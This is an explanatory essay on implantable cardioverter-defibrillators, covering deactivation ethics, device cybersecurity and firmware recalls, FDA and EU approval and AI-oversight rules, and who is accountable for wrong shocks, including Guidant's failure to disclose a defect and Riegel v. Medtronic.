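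A more serious worry is that deactivation hastens death. West Midlands Palliative Care advises staff to explain that deactivation will not cause death, but also that the ICD will no longer treat a lethal rhythm. Patients need to hear both points, and both are true. Switching off the shocks has no immediate effect, but a later arrhythmia may kill someone whom the ICD would have rescued. Defenders of deactivation reply that the heart disease is then the cause of death, whereas in euthanasia a doctor introduces a new cause of death. For a dying patient, death from an arrhythmia may also be gentler than the death they would face if the ICD kept them alive longer.

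This reply is harder to accept for a pacemaker in someone whose heart hardly beats without it, because death may follow soon after it is switched off. Relias Media's *Experts* describes an unconscious, dying patient whose family asked staff to switch off his pacemaker. The clinicians refused because they regarded it as euthanasia. The hospital's ethics committee reviewed the literature and found broad agreement that deactivation is not euthanasia, but some staff still thought it was wrong.

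### May a clinician decline?

According to Gerstenfeld, the Heart Rhythm Society's position is that specialists should switch off the treatment when a patient requests it in appropriate circumstances, or find a colleague who will. This seems a fair compromise. A doctor who objects doesn't have to do it personally, but patients usually can't deactivate an ICD without help, so refusing without a referral would leave them with a treatment they no longer consent to.

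Doctors may also want to deactivate an ICD against the patient's wishes. *The ethics of implantable devices* (2007), a commentary in a medical ethics journal, defends a right to do so when treatment is futile. The argument is weaker for an ICD than for a ventilator, because an implanted ICD takes up no hospital bed and may still end an arrhythmia in a dying patient. The main reason to switch it off is to spare the patient painful shocks, and a patient who can still decide is the best judge of whether they are worth enduring.

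### A patient who wanted his ICD removed

Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe a man who asked doctors to remove his ICD. They told him it had saved his life at least twice, and that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. He was competent to decide, but the ethics service spent more than eight months consulting, arguing with and cajoling him. He didn't change his mind. Pullman and Hodgkinson describe their own approach as aggressively paternalistic at times.

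Lantos writes in his reply that this should have been an easy case, because a competent adult who had lived with the treatment repeatedly asked for it to stop. But the man was not terminally ill, and he did not accept that he would be more likely to die without the ICD. He later had preventable cardiac events and regretted his decision. Lantos concludes that the clinicians were right to be uneasy but had the wrong principles. He also mentions the cost of the man's later care.

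His regret matters, but it doesn't settle whether the doctors should have refused. People are allowed to make medical decisions they later regret, and the cost of later care would count against many other refusals of treatment too. It matters more that he didn't believe the doctors' warning. He was entitled to take the chance if he understood their estimate and thought it too pessimistic. But if he could not apply the warning to himself at all, he may not have been competent to make this decision.

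Eight months is also a long time to live with an unwanted device. Some delay is reasonable before surgery, which carries risks and is hard to undo, but switching off the shocks takes minutes and staff can reverse it. A clinic that receives a similar request could check that the patient understands the danger, offer to deactivate the ICD soon, and keep discussing surgery afterwards.

### A channel that others could use

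An ICD that accepts new settings by radio could in principle accept them from someone unauthorized. Zeitler and Kramer (2021), in *What Should Cardiac Patients Know About Device Cybersecurity Prior to Implantation?*, knew of no reported case of this harming a patient. That is reassuring, although tampering might be hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction.

Former US Vice President Dick Cheney had his doctors disable the wireless function of his ICD. This made sense for someone with powerful enemies, but most patients would probably lose more than they gained, because remote monitoring improves care. Very strict access controls can also put patients at risk. If only the patient's own clinic could connect to the ICD, an emergency doctor in another city could not stop a series of wrong shocks. The Kingston team's method is a compromise, because the specialist can be far away but someone has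 to bring a programmer to the patient.

### The St. Jude Medical firmware correction

In August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware (the software built into a device) for pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott had bought, because someone with commercially available equipment could have gained access to them (*Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, 2017). The recall covered about 465,000 devices. The update took about three minutes and required a clinic visit, according to the American Hospital Association (2017), and the FDA asked doctors to discuss its risks and benefits with each patient.

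A similar correction for ICDs followed in April 2018. Abbott's *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018), a letter to doctors, recommended it for all eligible patients. For some models, the new firmware also improved detection of batteries that were running down too early, and the device would vibrate to warn the patient.

Patients had to weigh the small risk of leaving the security weakness in place against the small risk of installing the update. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, reported that the ICD might be unable to pace or shock while in back-up mode during installation. The FDA recommended installing the update at the next regular visit, or at another time that suited the patient and doctor, according to Healthcare Innovation's *FDA Safety Communication* (2018). The Heart Rhythm Society (2018) relayed advice from the FDA and Abbott against replacing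 the devices as a precaution.

For most patients, accepting the update was probably sensible. The interruption would happen in a clinic, where staff could respond, while a cyberattack or battery failure could happen anywhere. The case for updating was strongest for people whose ICD had the battery problem, since batteries had actually failed early. Patients who depended on constant pacing had more reason to ask how the clinic would manage an interruption.

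Patients don't always get a choice about changes to their device, or a prompt warning of a threat to it. Zeitler and Kramer describe reports in 2016 of a threat to the remote monitoring of one manufacturer's pacemakers. The FDA said nothing publicly until a correction was ready, which then downloaded without any action by patients. Waiting avoids alarming people who can do nothing yet, and it gives attackers less time. But in FDA consultations, patients said they wanted to know about a threat as soon as someone identified it, even if there was no remedy yet.

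A warning can also frighten patients. The writer Jameson Rich came across the FDA's notice about St. Jude ICDs a few days before his device was implanted. More than three years later, he wrote in an essay quoted by Longreads that he still feared it would misfire.

### Attacks on a manufacturer in 2026

Two incidents at Boston Scientific in 2026 affected the company's computer systems but not its implants. In May, intruders used deception to get into business applications and took personal data, including medical information, on more than 117,000 people. *Boston Scientific Notifies Customers About Personal Data Breach* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the notification letter appeared on the Texas attorney general's website only on 19 November, more than six months later. The company said its devices were unaffected.

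The second incident, on 25 August, affected remote monitoring of heart patients. Boston Scientific's *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026) states that implants, programmers and existing home monitoring continued to work, but that clinics could not activate remote monitoring for new patients. The company announced on 8 September that clinics could do so again. Until then, new ICDs could shock patients but could not alert their clinics from home.

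## What must a manufacturer show before such a device may act on its own?

The manufacturer of a new ICD must show regulators that the device is safe and that its shocks work, mainly with laboratory tests and a clinical trial. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires proof that a person could stop a particular shock. From August 2028, EU law will require human oversight of high-risk AI in medical devices, but the requirement probably won't affect today's ICDs, because their software follows rules that engineers wrote.

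### Premarket approval in the United States

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and ICDs belong to the highest, class III. Manufacturers can bring many lower-risk devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. A class III device generally needs premarket approval, which requires the FDA to review evidence on that particular device and find reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Approval also protects the manufacturer from many lawsuits.

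Medtronic's Aurora is a useful example because its lead lies under the breastbone, where no ICD on the US market had placed one before. According to the FDA's summary, Medtronic began with tests on the bench, in animals and in human cadavers. It removed leads from sheep up to three years after implantation, and used cadavers to measure how posture strains the lead. It also tested the firmware against written requirements. Firmware tests of this kind can show that the software follows its designers' rules, but not that those rules pick out the right heart rhythms.

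The clinical trial ran at 46 centres in 17 countries, and doctors attempted the implantation in 316 people. There was no comparison group. Medtronic instead had to beat two targets fixed in advance, and the lower end of the plausible range had to exceed the target, not just the result itself:

| Question | Target | Result | Lower end of plausible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did shocks end the arrhythmia that doctors started during implantation? | Above 88% | 98.7% (298 of 302 people) | 96.6% |
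| Were patients free of major complications after six months? | Above 79% | 92.6% | 89.0% |

A patient passed the shock test if one 20-joule shock ended the arrhythmia, or if 30-joule shocks ended two in a row. The device can store 40 joules, so this left a margin. A complication counted as major if it was related to the device or the operation and led to death, a hospital stay, another operation on the system or permanent loss of the shock function.

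The 98.7% success rate excludes 14 people who never started or never finished the shock test, half of them because the lead picked up too weak a signal. Counting all 14 as failures lowers the rate to 94.3%, which would still meet the target.

The bigger weakness is that neither target covered inappropriate shocks. A test during implantation shows that the device can sense and end ventricular fibrillation (VF), but not how well the software separates VT from SVT or from electrical noise in daily life. The trial recorded 28 inappropriate shocks among its serious device-related events, and the FDA judged the one-year rate comparable to that of existing ICDs. The trial's rate of 9.8% was not far above that in the older EFFORTLESS study of subcutaneous ICDs, but it was about three times the 3.1% in UNTOUCHED, so the FDA's judgment depends on which study is used for comparison.

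The participants were also younger than most people who receive an ICD, with an average age of 54. The trial excluded people with an ejection fraction below 20%, earlier surgery through the breastbone or a need for regular pacing, so its results are less certain to apply to older and sicker patients.

The FDA did not consult its advisory panel of outside experts, because it considered the information largely the same as what the panel had already seen. It also made the decision without patients' views. That is a pity for a device that acts on its own, since patients could have said how they weigh a wrong shock against a missed arrhythmia.

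### Faults that appear later

One trial participant's device passed two shock tests during the operation but could not charge when doctors then tried to use it to end an atrial arrhythmia. Medtronic traced the failure to a previously unknown interaction between software and hardware that could lock the high-voltage circuit. In March 2021 it sent hospitals programming advice to prevent this, and in November the FDA approved corrected software. Three leads also fractured. The third fractured 34 months after implantation, and an alarm from the device alerted the patient.

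A trial of this size can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one person in 300, there is about a 37% chance that none of the 299 people who left the operation with an Aurora will have it:

(1 − 1/300)²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37

The FDA therefore made further study a condition of approval. Medtronic must follow at least 500 patients in a registry for up to ten years, with clinical data every six months. With 500 patients, the chance of missing the same fault falls to about 19%. The registry's main target is for more than 79% of patients to remain free of complications related to the device or procedure at five years. The secondary measures have no pass mark, but Medtronic must report on sensing and detection, battery failures, deaths and how well shocks end naturally occurring arrhythmias, and should record inappropriate shocks where possible.

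### The FDA's advice on closed-loop devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) defines a closed-loop device as one that uses sensor readings to automatically adjust or maintain something in the body, such as blood pressure, by delivering or removing energy or a substance. The device has a sensor, an algorithm that determines the treatment and an actuator that delivers it. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose and ventilators that respond to blood oxygen.

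An ICD fits this description fairly well. Its lead senses the heart rhythm, its software decides whether to shock, its capacitor delivers the shock, and the device then checks the result. But the FDA says only that elements of the guidance "may be applicable" to active implants, and it names pacemakers and neurostimulators but not ICDs. It adds that implants may raise further issues, such as the effects of long-term use.

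The guidance accepts that automation can help when there is no time for manual control, but warns that it creates hazards of its own:

- **Algorithm flaws.** The rules or calculations may be wrong for some patients or situations.
- **Lack of transparency.** The user may not understand what the device is doing or why.
- **Automation bias.** The user may believe the device without checking.

Only the first can directly cause a wrong shock, because nobody is supervising the ICD when it fires. The other two matter afterwards, in the clinic. A clinician who assumes a shock was correct may not look closely at the electrogram and may miss a damaged lead that will cause more shocks.

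The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how patients differ and change over time. In a patient with an ICD, for example, the T wave may grow years after the operation until the device counts it as a second heartbeat. If the algorithm follows written rules, the manufacturer should check the clinical evidence behind them and whether the device applies them as the studies did. The FDA's example is a drug dose that clinicians in a study adjusted once an hour but a machine adjusts more often. A similar problem arises when settings from a trial of one ICD brand are used in another brand that counts heartbeats differently.

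### Fallback when the device cannot trust its signal

A closed-loop device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. A drug pump that loses its sensor, for example, might continue at a fixed rate and alert a nurse. The FDA recommends that fallback modes let the user take over safely, and that manufacturers account for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

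This advice is hard to apply to an ICD because usually nobody can take over. The engineers have to choose the fallback in advance, and neither shocking nor withholding shocks is always safe. A device that withholds shocks when the signal looks like noise may miss VF, but one that shocks anyway may give a patient with a broken lead several shocks while awake. Existing ICDs use different fallbacks for different faults. Medtronic's Cobalt XT withholds detection when it identifies lead noise, while a Boston Scientific device becomes more likely to shock when it lacks a template of a normal beat. A manufacturer should be able to justify each choice with evidence about which error is more common and more harmful.

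The FDA's recommendations on the user interface depend on someone being able to read a display. It recommends that the device show its current mode, how much treatment it has given, why it changed mode and when it is nearing its limits. An ICD can show little of this during an arrhythmia, but it can sound or vibrate when it detects a fault, and the clinic's programmer can display the rest later. The FDA also recommends a log detailed enough to find the cause of a failure, which stored electrograms already partly provide.

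All of this is advice, and manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance gives no specific advice on designing clinical studies or using machine learning, although it calls for manufacturers that use machine learning to describe the model, its training and how well the data represent the intended patients.

The FDA's guidance on physiologic closed-loop control came too late to shape the Aurora trial. The agency published the draft two months after the last implantation attempt and the final version three weeks before approval. In response to industry comments, the FDA added two items to the guidance's list of risks. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that GE asked the agency to include sensors that drift out of calibration, and that a Medtronic division asked it to include sensors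 that fail.

### Approving software changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a significant change to an approved ICD. This is awkward for a learned model, which engineers may want to retrain whenever they have more recordings. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes along with the device. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new application for each one. This also applies to devices that need premarket approval.

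FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may need a new application.

Suppose an ICD used a learned model to tell VT from SVT. Its plan might allow retraining on new electrograms, provided that each version caused fewer wrong shocks on a fixed set of test recordings and missed no more VF than the version before. The second condition is demanding because missed VF should be very rare. If a model misses none of 300 VF recordings, each from a different person, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. Reducing that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 recordings without a miss:

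upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of recordings

A plan that allowed a new version after a few dozen successful tests would offer little protection. Recordings cannot show how a heart would respond to new pacing, so changes to pacing would have to be tested in a simulator or in patients.

Plans suit improvements that engineers can foresee. They would not have covered the Aurora's locked circuit, because nobody knew about the fault. They also work better when every device runs the same model. If a server retrains the model for each patient, the manufacturer has thousands of versions to test.

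### The FDA's other guidance on AI

The FDA's broader guidance on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft labelled "Not for implementation". It covers what manufacturers should submit and how they should manage a model over its lifetime. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the twelve months from October 2026, up from the second tier on its previous list.

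In August 2026 the FDA also published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text. ICDs do not need generative AI, and MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. But the paper's idea of setting the level of scrutiny partly by how independently the software acts would suit ICDs too. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale from giving information to acting without supervision, and an ICD would be at the unsupervised end.

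The paper is not policy, however, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that the paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority for these approaches.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on software that advises clinicians. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the new version omits automation bias and the urgency of a decision, which previously helped determine whether such software counted as a medical device. The change does not loosen the rules for ICDs, which treat patients directly, but it could affect software that recommends ICD settings or interprets recordings, where automation bias is a risk.

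### Certification in the European Union

To sell an ICD in the EU, a manufacturer applies to a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. No central EU agency approves ICDs. For a class III implant, the notified body examines the design documents, the clinical evidence and the manufacturer's quality system. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can sell the device throughout the EU. Medtronic began selling the Aurora in Europe in September 2023, a month before the US approval.

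Many older devices still have certificates under earlier EU rules. The German article *Medizin-KI* gives the end of 2027 as the deadline for class III implants to move to the current rules.

Those current rules may soon change. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision, which was before the European Parliament and the member states' governments in 2026. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) lists several changes that could matter for ICDs:

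| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certificates | Renewal on a fixed five-year cycle | Continuing review based on risk |
| Reports on certain serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 30 days |
| Regular safety reports for high-risk devices | Every year | Every two years after the first year |
| Risk class | ICDs are in class III | A lower class for some active implants |

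The proposal would also let manufacturers rely more on bench tests and computer models. Continuing review could suit ICDs better than a fixed date, because a lead may start to fail at any time. But continuing review needs prompt data, and the proposal would make some reports slower and less frequent. Whether ICDs would move to a lower class depends on the final text.

### When the AI Act applies to an implant

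The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if a notified body has to assess the device. A learned model that decided when an ICD shocks would almost certainly count as high-risk.

Today's ICDs probably fall outside the Act. It defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Two ICDs could therefore shock patients in the same way, without asking, and only the one with a learned model would have to meet the Act's oversight duty. Engineers can trace a written rule more easily, which is some reason for the difference, but the patient is no more able to intervene with one device than with the other.

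The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A device model already on the market by then comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched an ICD with a learned detector in early 2028 could therefore avoid the oversight duty for years.

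The Omnibus also tries to reduce duplication. The EU exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but gave medical devices a narrower concession. A companion chapter of Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) says that some AI Act requirements will not apply where the device rules already protect people at least as well. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. The AI Act's duty of human oversight may well still apply, because the device rules contain no equally explicit duty.

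Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems fair for ICDs, because the Omnibus changes when the oversight duty applies but does not settle what it would mean for an implant.

### Oversight when nobody can intervene in time

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar control. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

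If this requirement meant that somebody must be able to veto every shock, no ICD with a learned detector could comply, because VF leaves no time to ask anyone. The idea of a safe stop also fits ICDs badly, because one that stops during VF leaves the patient without a rescue.

The requirement that measures suit the setting allows a more workable reading, in which people oversee the device over longer periods than a single shock:

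| Time available | Who can act | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds, during VF | Nobody | The device follows the settings it already has |
| Minutes, during repeated wrong shocks | Ambulance or hospital staff | Suspend the shocks with a magnet |
| Days or weeks | The clinic | Read the electrogram and change the settings |
| Months | The manufacturer and regulators | Compare errors across patients and correct or withdraw the software |

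Counting a later review as oversight under Article 14 is defensible only if the review actually happens. Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risk, and a clinic that finds the cause of one wrong shock can prevent the next. Critics could object that this empties the word "oversight" of meaning, and they would be right about the first wrong shock, since reviewing it a week later does nothing for the person who received it.

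A device with a learned detector could keep hand-written limits that the model cannot override, such as a maximum time for withholding a shock and a heart rate above which it is not allowed to withhold one. Clinicians should be able to switch the model off and return to the older rules. The device should also store the model's output beside the electrogram so a reviewer can see what led to the shock.

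Oversight also requires someone to receive the recordings. An incident like the one at Boston Scientific in August 2026, which kept clinics from activating remote monitoring for new patients, weakens that oversight even though the ICDs keep working.

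## Who is accountable when the device acts wrongly or fails to act?

Responsibility for a wrong shock depends on its cause, which the recording stored in the ICD often reveals. The manufacturer is usually responsible for a defective lead or flawed software, and the clinic for a poor setting or a warning it ignored, but some wrong shocks happen even though everyone did their job well. Even when the manufacturer is responsible, an American patient may be unable to sue it, because a 2008 Supreme Court ruling bars many claims over approved devices. New EU rules make claims against manufacturers easier to prove.

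### One wrong shock, four possible causes

Suppose an ICD shocks a woman who is climbing the stairs, fully awake. Her clinic reads the device and finds that she was not in VT or VF. There are at least four possible causes:

| Cause | Evidence for it | Who would usually answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fractured lead | Signals too fast and erratic to come from the heart, and a sudden change in the lead's electrical resistance | The manufacturer if this model breaks unusually often, the clinic if it ignored an alert |
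| Poor setting | A normal fast heartbeat in a treatment zone that started too low or acted too soon | The clinician who chose or kept the setting |
| Flaw in the algorithm | A rhythm the software should have recognised, and similar errors in other patients | The manufacturer |
| Unavoidable error | An SVT that resembled VT on every available test, despite good settings | Nobody is at fault, but the clinic still owes her an explanation |

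A fractured lead produces bursts of noise when the broken ends of the wire touch. The intervals between signals may be as short as 130 ms, equivalent to about 460 beats a minute, which is faster than the ventricles can beat. These short intervals help identify a fracture, but assigning blame is harder. If many leads of the same model break early, the design is probably at fault, but a single lead that breaks after fifteen years may have worn out. A surgeon can also cause a fracture by placing the lead where the collarbone and first rib pinch it. A laboratory can examine the removed lead, but it often belongs to the manufacturer, which has an interest in the result. If the device had sounded an alert a week earlier and the clinic had not responded, the clinic would share the blame.

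Now suppose the lead was intact, but the woman's heart reached 175 beats a minute on the stairs and the ICD was set to treat rhythms of 170 or more after 2.5 seconds, as in MADIT-RIT's conventional programme. The electrogram would show beats of normal shape that sped up gradually. The device programmer lists the settings, and her medical record should show who chose them and why. A low threshold is defensible if she once fainted from a slow VT, but hard to defend if she has never had a dangerous arrhythmia. The manufacturer may share responsibility if the clinician left a poor default setting in place, and so may a company representative who entered a setting the doctor had not ordered.

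An algorithm can be flawed in two ways. The software may not do what its designers specified, which engineers can check by running the woman's recording through the same version. Or the specification itself may be worse than it should be. One recording cannot prove the second flaw, because every detector makes some mistakes.

Investigators need error rates to tell a flawed algorithm from bad luck. If 3% of patients normally receive a wrong shock in a year, a group of 1,000 should have about 30 cases. If 45 receive one in the year after a software update, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many less than 1% of the time. But a clinic with 50 such patients would expect only one or two cases a year and could not detect the same increase. Usually only a manufacturer, a regulator or a large registry has enough data to do so.

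An error counts as unavoidable only after investigators have ruled out the other causes. For example, a device may shock a patient during an SVT that starts abruptly, runs at a regular rate and takes an unusual path through the ventricles, so that its beats no longer match the stored template. Better technology might have prevented the shock, so an error that is unavoidable today may be avoidable in ten years.

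The same causes can make an ICD fail to treat VF, but the device may then have no recording that shows which of them caused the failure.

### What the electrogram shows and who can read it

The record of an episode typically includes the electrical signal, the interval between beats, the device's label for each beat, and the time and result of each treatment. A specialist can compare the labels with the signal and see, for example, that the device labelled a T wave as a heartbeat. The record does not include blood pressure or show whether the patient was awake. The device's memory is limited and new episodes can overwrite old ones, so the clinic should save the recording soon after a disputed shock.

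Each manufacturer's programmer generally reads only that manufacturer's devices. Clinicians can read the full record, and the manufacturer's staff often help them interpret it. Patients usually see only what the clinic gives them. US law lets patients obtain their records from clinics and insurers, but generally not from device manufacturers.

Hugo Campos, whose heart muscle is abnormally thick, received a Medtronic ICD in 2007. It sent data to the company and his clinic but not to him, though he wanted to see how his arrhythmias related to his daily habits. After losing his health insurance, he bought a used ICD programmer online and took a course for technicians.

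American copyright law prohibits people from breaking digital locks, so Campos and others asked for an exemption for medical devices. The Librarian of Congress granted one in October 2015. At first it covered only patients who passively intercepted signals their implants were already sending, partly because extra transmissions could drain the battery. Later versions are broader. The exemption lets patients get around a lock, but it does not require companies to hand over data or explain its format. The EU's Data Act goes further and gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. Its introductory text mentions medical devices.

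Karen Sandler, an American lawyer with the same heart condition, wanted to know how the software worked before she received an ICD. She asked manufacturers for the source code, the human-readable text of the program, and offered to keep it confidential, but none agreed. When she was pregnant, her ICD misclassified harmless palpitations as a dangerous rhythm and shocked her, and she took medication to slow her heart.

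Campos's request would help more patients than Sandler's, because an electrogram can provide evidence about all four causes, while source code mainly helps to find flaws in the algorithm. But independent experts who could inspect the code might find an error before it hurt anyone. Manufacturers worry that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help attackers. Confidential inspection would largely protect the trade secrets, and keeping the code secret does little to stop attackers, who can extract software from a used device.

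### Guidant's failure to disclose

Even a patient with full access to her own data could not have found the fault in Guidant's defibrillators. Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student, died while cycling in Utah in March 2005, after his Ventak Prizm 2 DR short-circuited as it tried to shock him. Guidant had known since 2002 that this model's internal insulation could deteriorate and cause a short circuit. It changed the design that year, but did not tell doctors and kept selling devices it had already built to the old design.

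Oukrop's doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, urged Guidant to warn other doctors. When the company refused, Maron and Hauser told the New York Times. Guidant informed doctors in May 2005, just before the newspaper published the story, and the FDA announced a recall in June. By then the company knew of 26 failures among roughly 26,000 devices.

Guidant argued that failures were rare and that replacing the devices could do more harm than good. That was reasonable, since the known failure rate was only about 1 in 1,000 and an operation can cause serious infection, but it did not justify keeping the fault from doctors and patients. If they had known, doctors could have chosen another model for new patients, and existing patients at the highest risk could have decided for themselves whether to have their devices replaced.

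In 2010 Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours over misleading and late reports to the FDA. The charges did not cover the short circuit itself. In 2011 a court ordered Guidant to pay more than $296 million. Boston Scientific had earlier agreed to pay patients up to $240 million in a settlement.

### Reports and recalls of AI devices

Patients and doctors can look for patterns in the FDA's public database of device problems, but its reports are weak evidence of what caused a problem. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of devices that use AI. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the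 same incident, and that they cannot establish blame on their own.

According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's LINQ monitors missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors are implanted loop recorders, and the company uses AI to filter their recordings. None of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data, and had told the FDA that "user confusion" caused some incidents, but it declined to explain every case fully.

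Medtronic may be right, but nobody outside the company can check this from the published information. Even if the algorithm worked, a display problem could cause harm, since a clinician who cannot see an arrhythmia cannot respond to it. The monitors deliver no treatment, so these reports don't show that AI has caused a wrong shock.

The most serious allegations in the investigation concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the device gained AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events afterwards. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. The increase alone does not establish whether the AI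 caused harm, because the second period was longer and surgeons may have used TruDi more often.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence, because a manufacturer or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls. Seventy-nine recalls (43.4%) came within a year of the device reaching the market, about twice the proportion for all devices cleared by the same route.

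Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it. However, they counted each pairing of a device and a recall number separately, so one fault could count several times. Nearly all the devices had reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to an earlier device, often without being tested in patients, whereas an ICD needs premarket approval.

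Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar overall recall rate, with 43 of 903 devices recalled. Problems with how people used a device had one of the strongest links to recall (hazard ratio 3.33), although the plausible range of 0.97 to 10.71 just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Only 6 of the devices were implants, and manufacturers had recalled 2 of them. With so few, the true share of implants recalled could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%, so the study provides almost no information about implants.

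### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be responsible when a machine makes a mistake. In a 2004 article, Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. The makers of a machine that learns from experience cannot fully predict what it will do, and its users cannot control it. He concluded that neither group can fairly be blamed, and called this the responsibility gap.

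In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) extend the argument to medical devices, using the ICD as an example. The patient doesn't control the shock, so they can't be accountable for its consequences. The paper describes liability for these devices as "largely unresolved". In a shorter essay, *Mind the accountability gap*, Kellmeyer asks whether the engineer, the manufacturer or the regulator takes on the patient's accountability, or whether so many people share it that nobody can be held responsible.

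The ICD does not fit Matthias's responsibility gap well. Kellmeyer and colleagues themselves say that a device has no autonomy if its engineers determined all its actions in advance. Today's ICDs follow written rules, so an engineer can work out exactly how one will respond to a given signal. Responsibility is hard to assign mainly because engineers, clinicians and regulators all contribute to the result, though good records can usually show what each contributed.

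One possible reply is that engineers remain accountable for what the software does, even if it learns, because they decide how much freedom to give it. Kellmeyer and colleagues mention this reply but do not pursue it.

The reply seems right about accountability, though not always about blame. A manufacturer can know that some patients will receive wrong shocks without knowing which ones. Society expects a drug company that knows of a rare side effect to measure the risk, warn people and withdraw the drug if the risk is too high. The company that trains a detector can have the same duties, while the regulator answers for approving it and the clinician for choosing it. There may be no one who deserves blame for a particular shock, but that is also true of an unavoidable error under written rules.

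Giving patients more control would also give them more responsibility. Kellmeyer and colleagues argue that someone who ignores a warning of an epileptic seizure may be accountable for the consequences. By the same reasoning, a LifeVest wearer who keeps delaying the shock until he faints bears some responsibility for his injuries. An ICD patient bears no such responsibility, because she agreed to the device but had no say in the individual shock.

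### What a learned model would change

A flaw in a learned detector would be harder to explain, because no single rule would be at fault. Investigators could still run the same recording through the network, alter parts of the signal to see which ones change the score, and check whether the older rules would also have triggered a shock. They could also measure the network's errors on thousands of other recordings, which is the better test of whether it is defective. These tests require the exact version that was running at the time. If a server retrains the model for each patient, the manufacturer has to archive every version, or the next update may erase the evidence.

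A detector trained on patient data may leave the clinician with fewer settings to choose, which would probably shift responsibility towards the manufacturer. The clinician would still have to justify using it in a patient very different from those in the training data, if the manufacturer had disclosed what kinds of patients those were.

### Why many American patients cannot sue the manufacturer

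In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law bars many lawsuits over devices with premarket approval. While treating a blocked heart artery, Charles Riegel's doctor had inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter beyond the pressure stated on its label, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued, claiming that the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture violated New York law.

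The court's reasoning has four steps:

1. A 1976 law prohibits states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.
2. Premarket approval creates federal requirements for that particular device, because the manufacturer must build it almost exactly as approved.
3. A state's rules on negligence and defective products are also requirements, even when a jury enforces them by awarding damages.
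4. A verdict that an approved design was unsafe would therefore impose an additional state requirement, which the 1976 law forbids.

Justice Scalia also made the practical argument that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the patients it helped. This has some force for ICDs, because a jury would see the woman whom the device shocked on the stairs but not the people whose VF the same sensitive software had detected.

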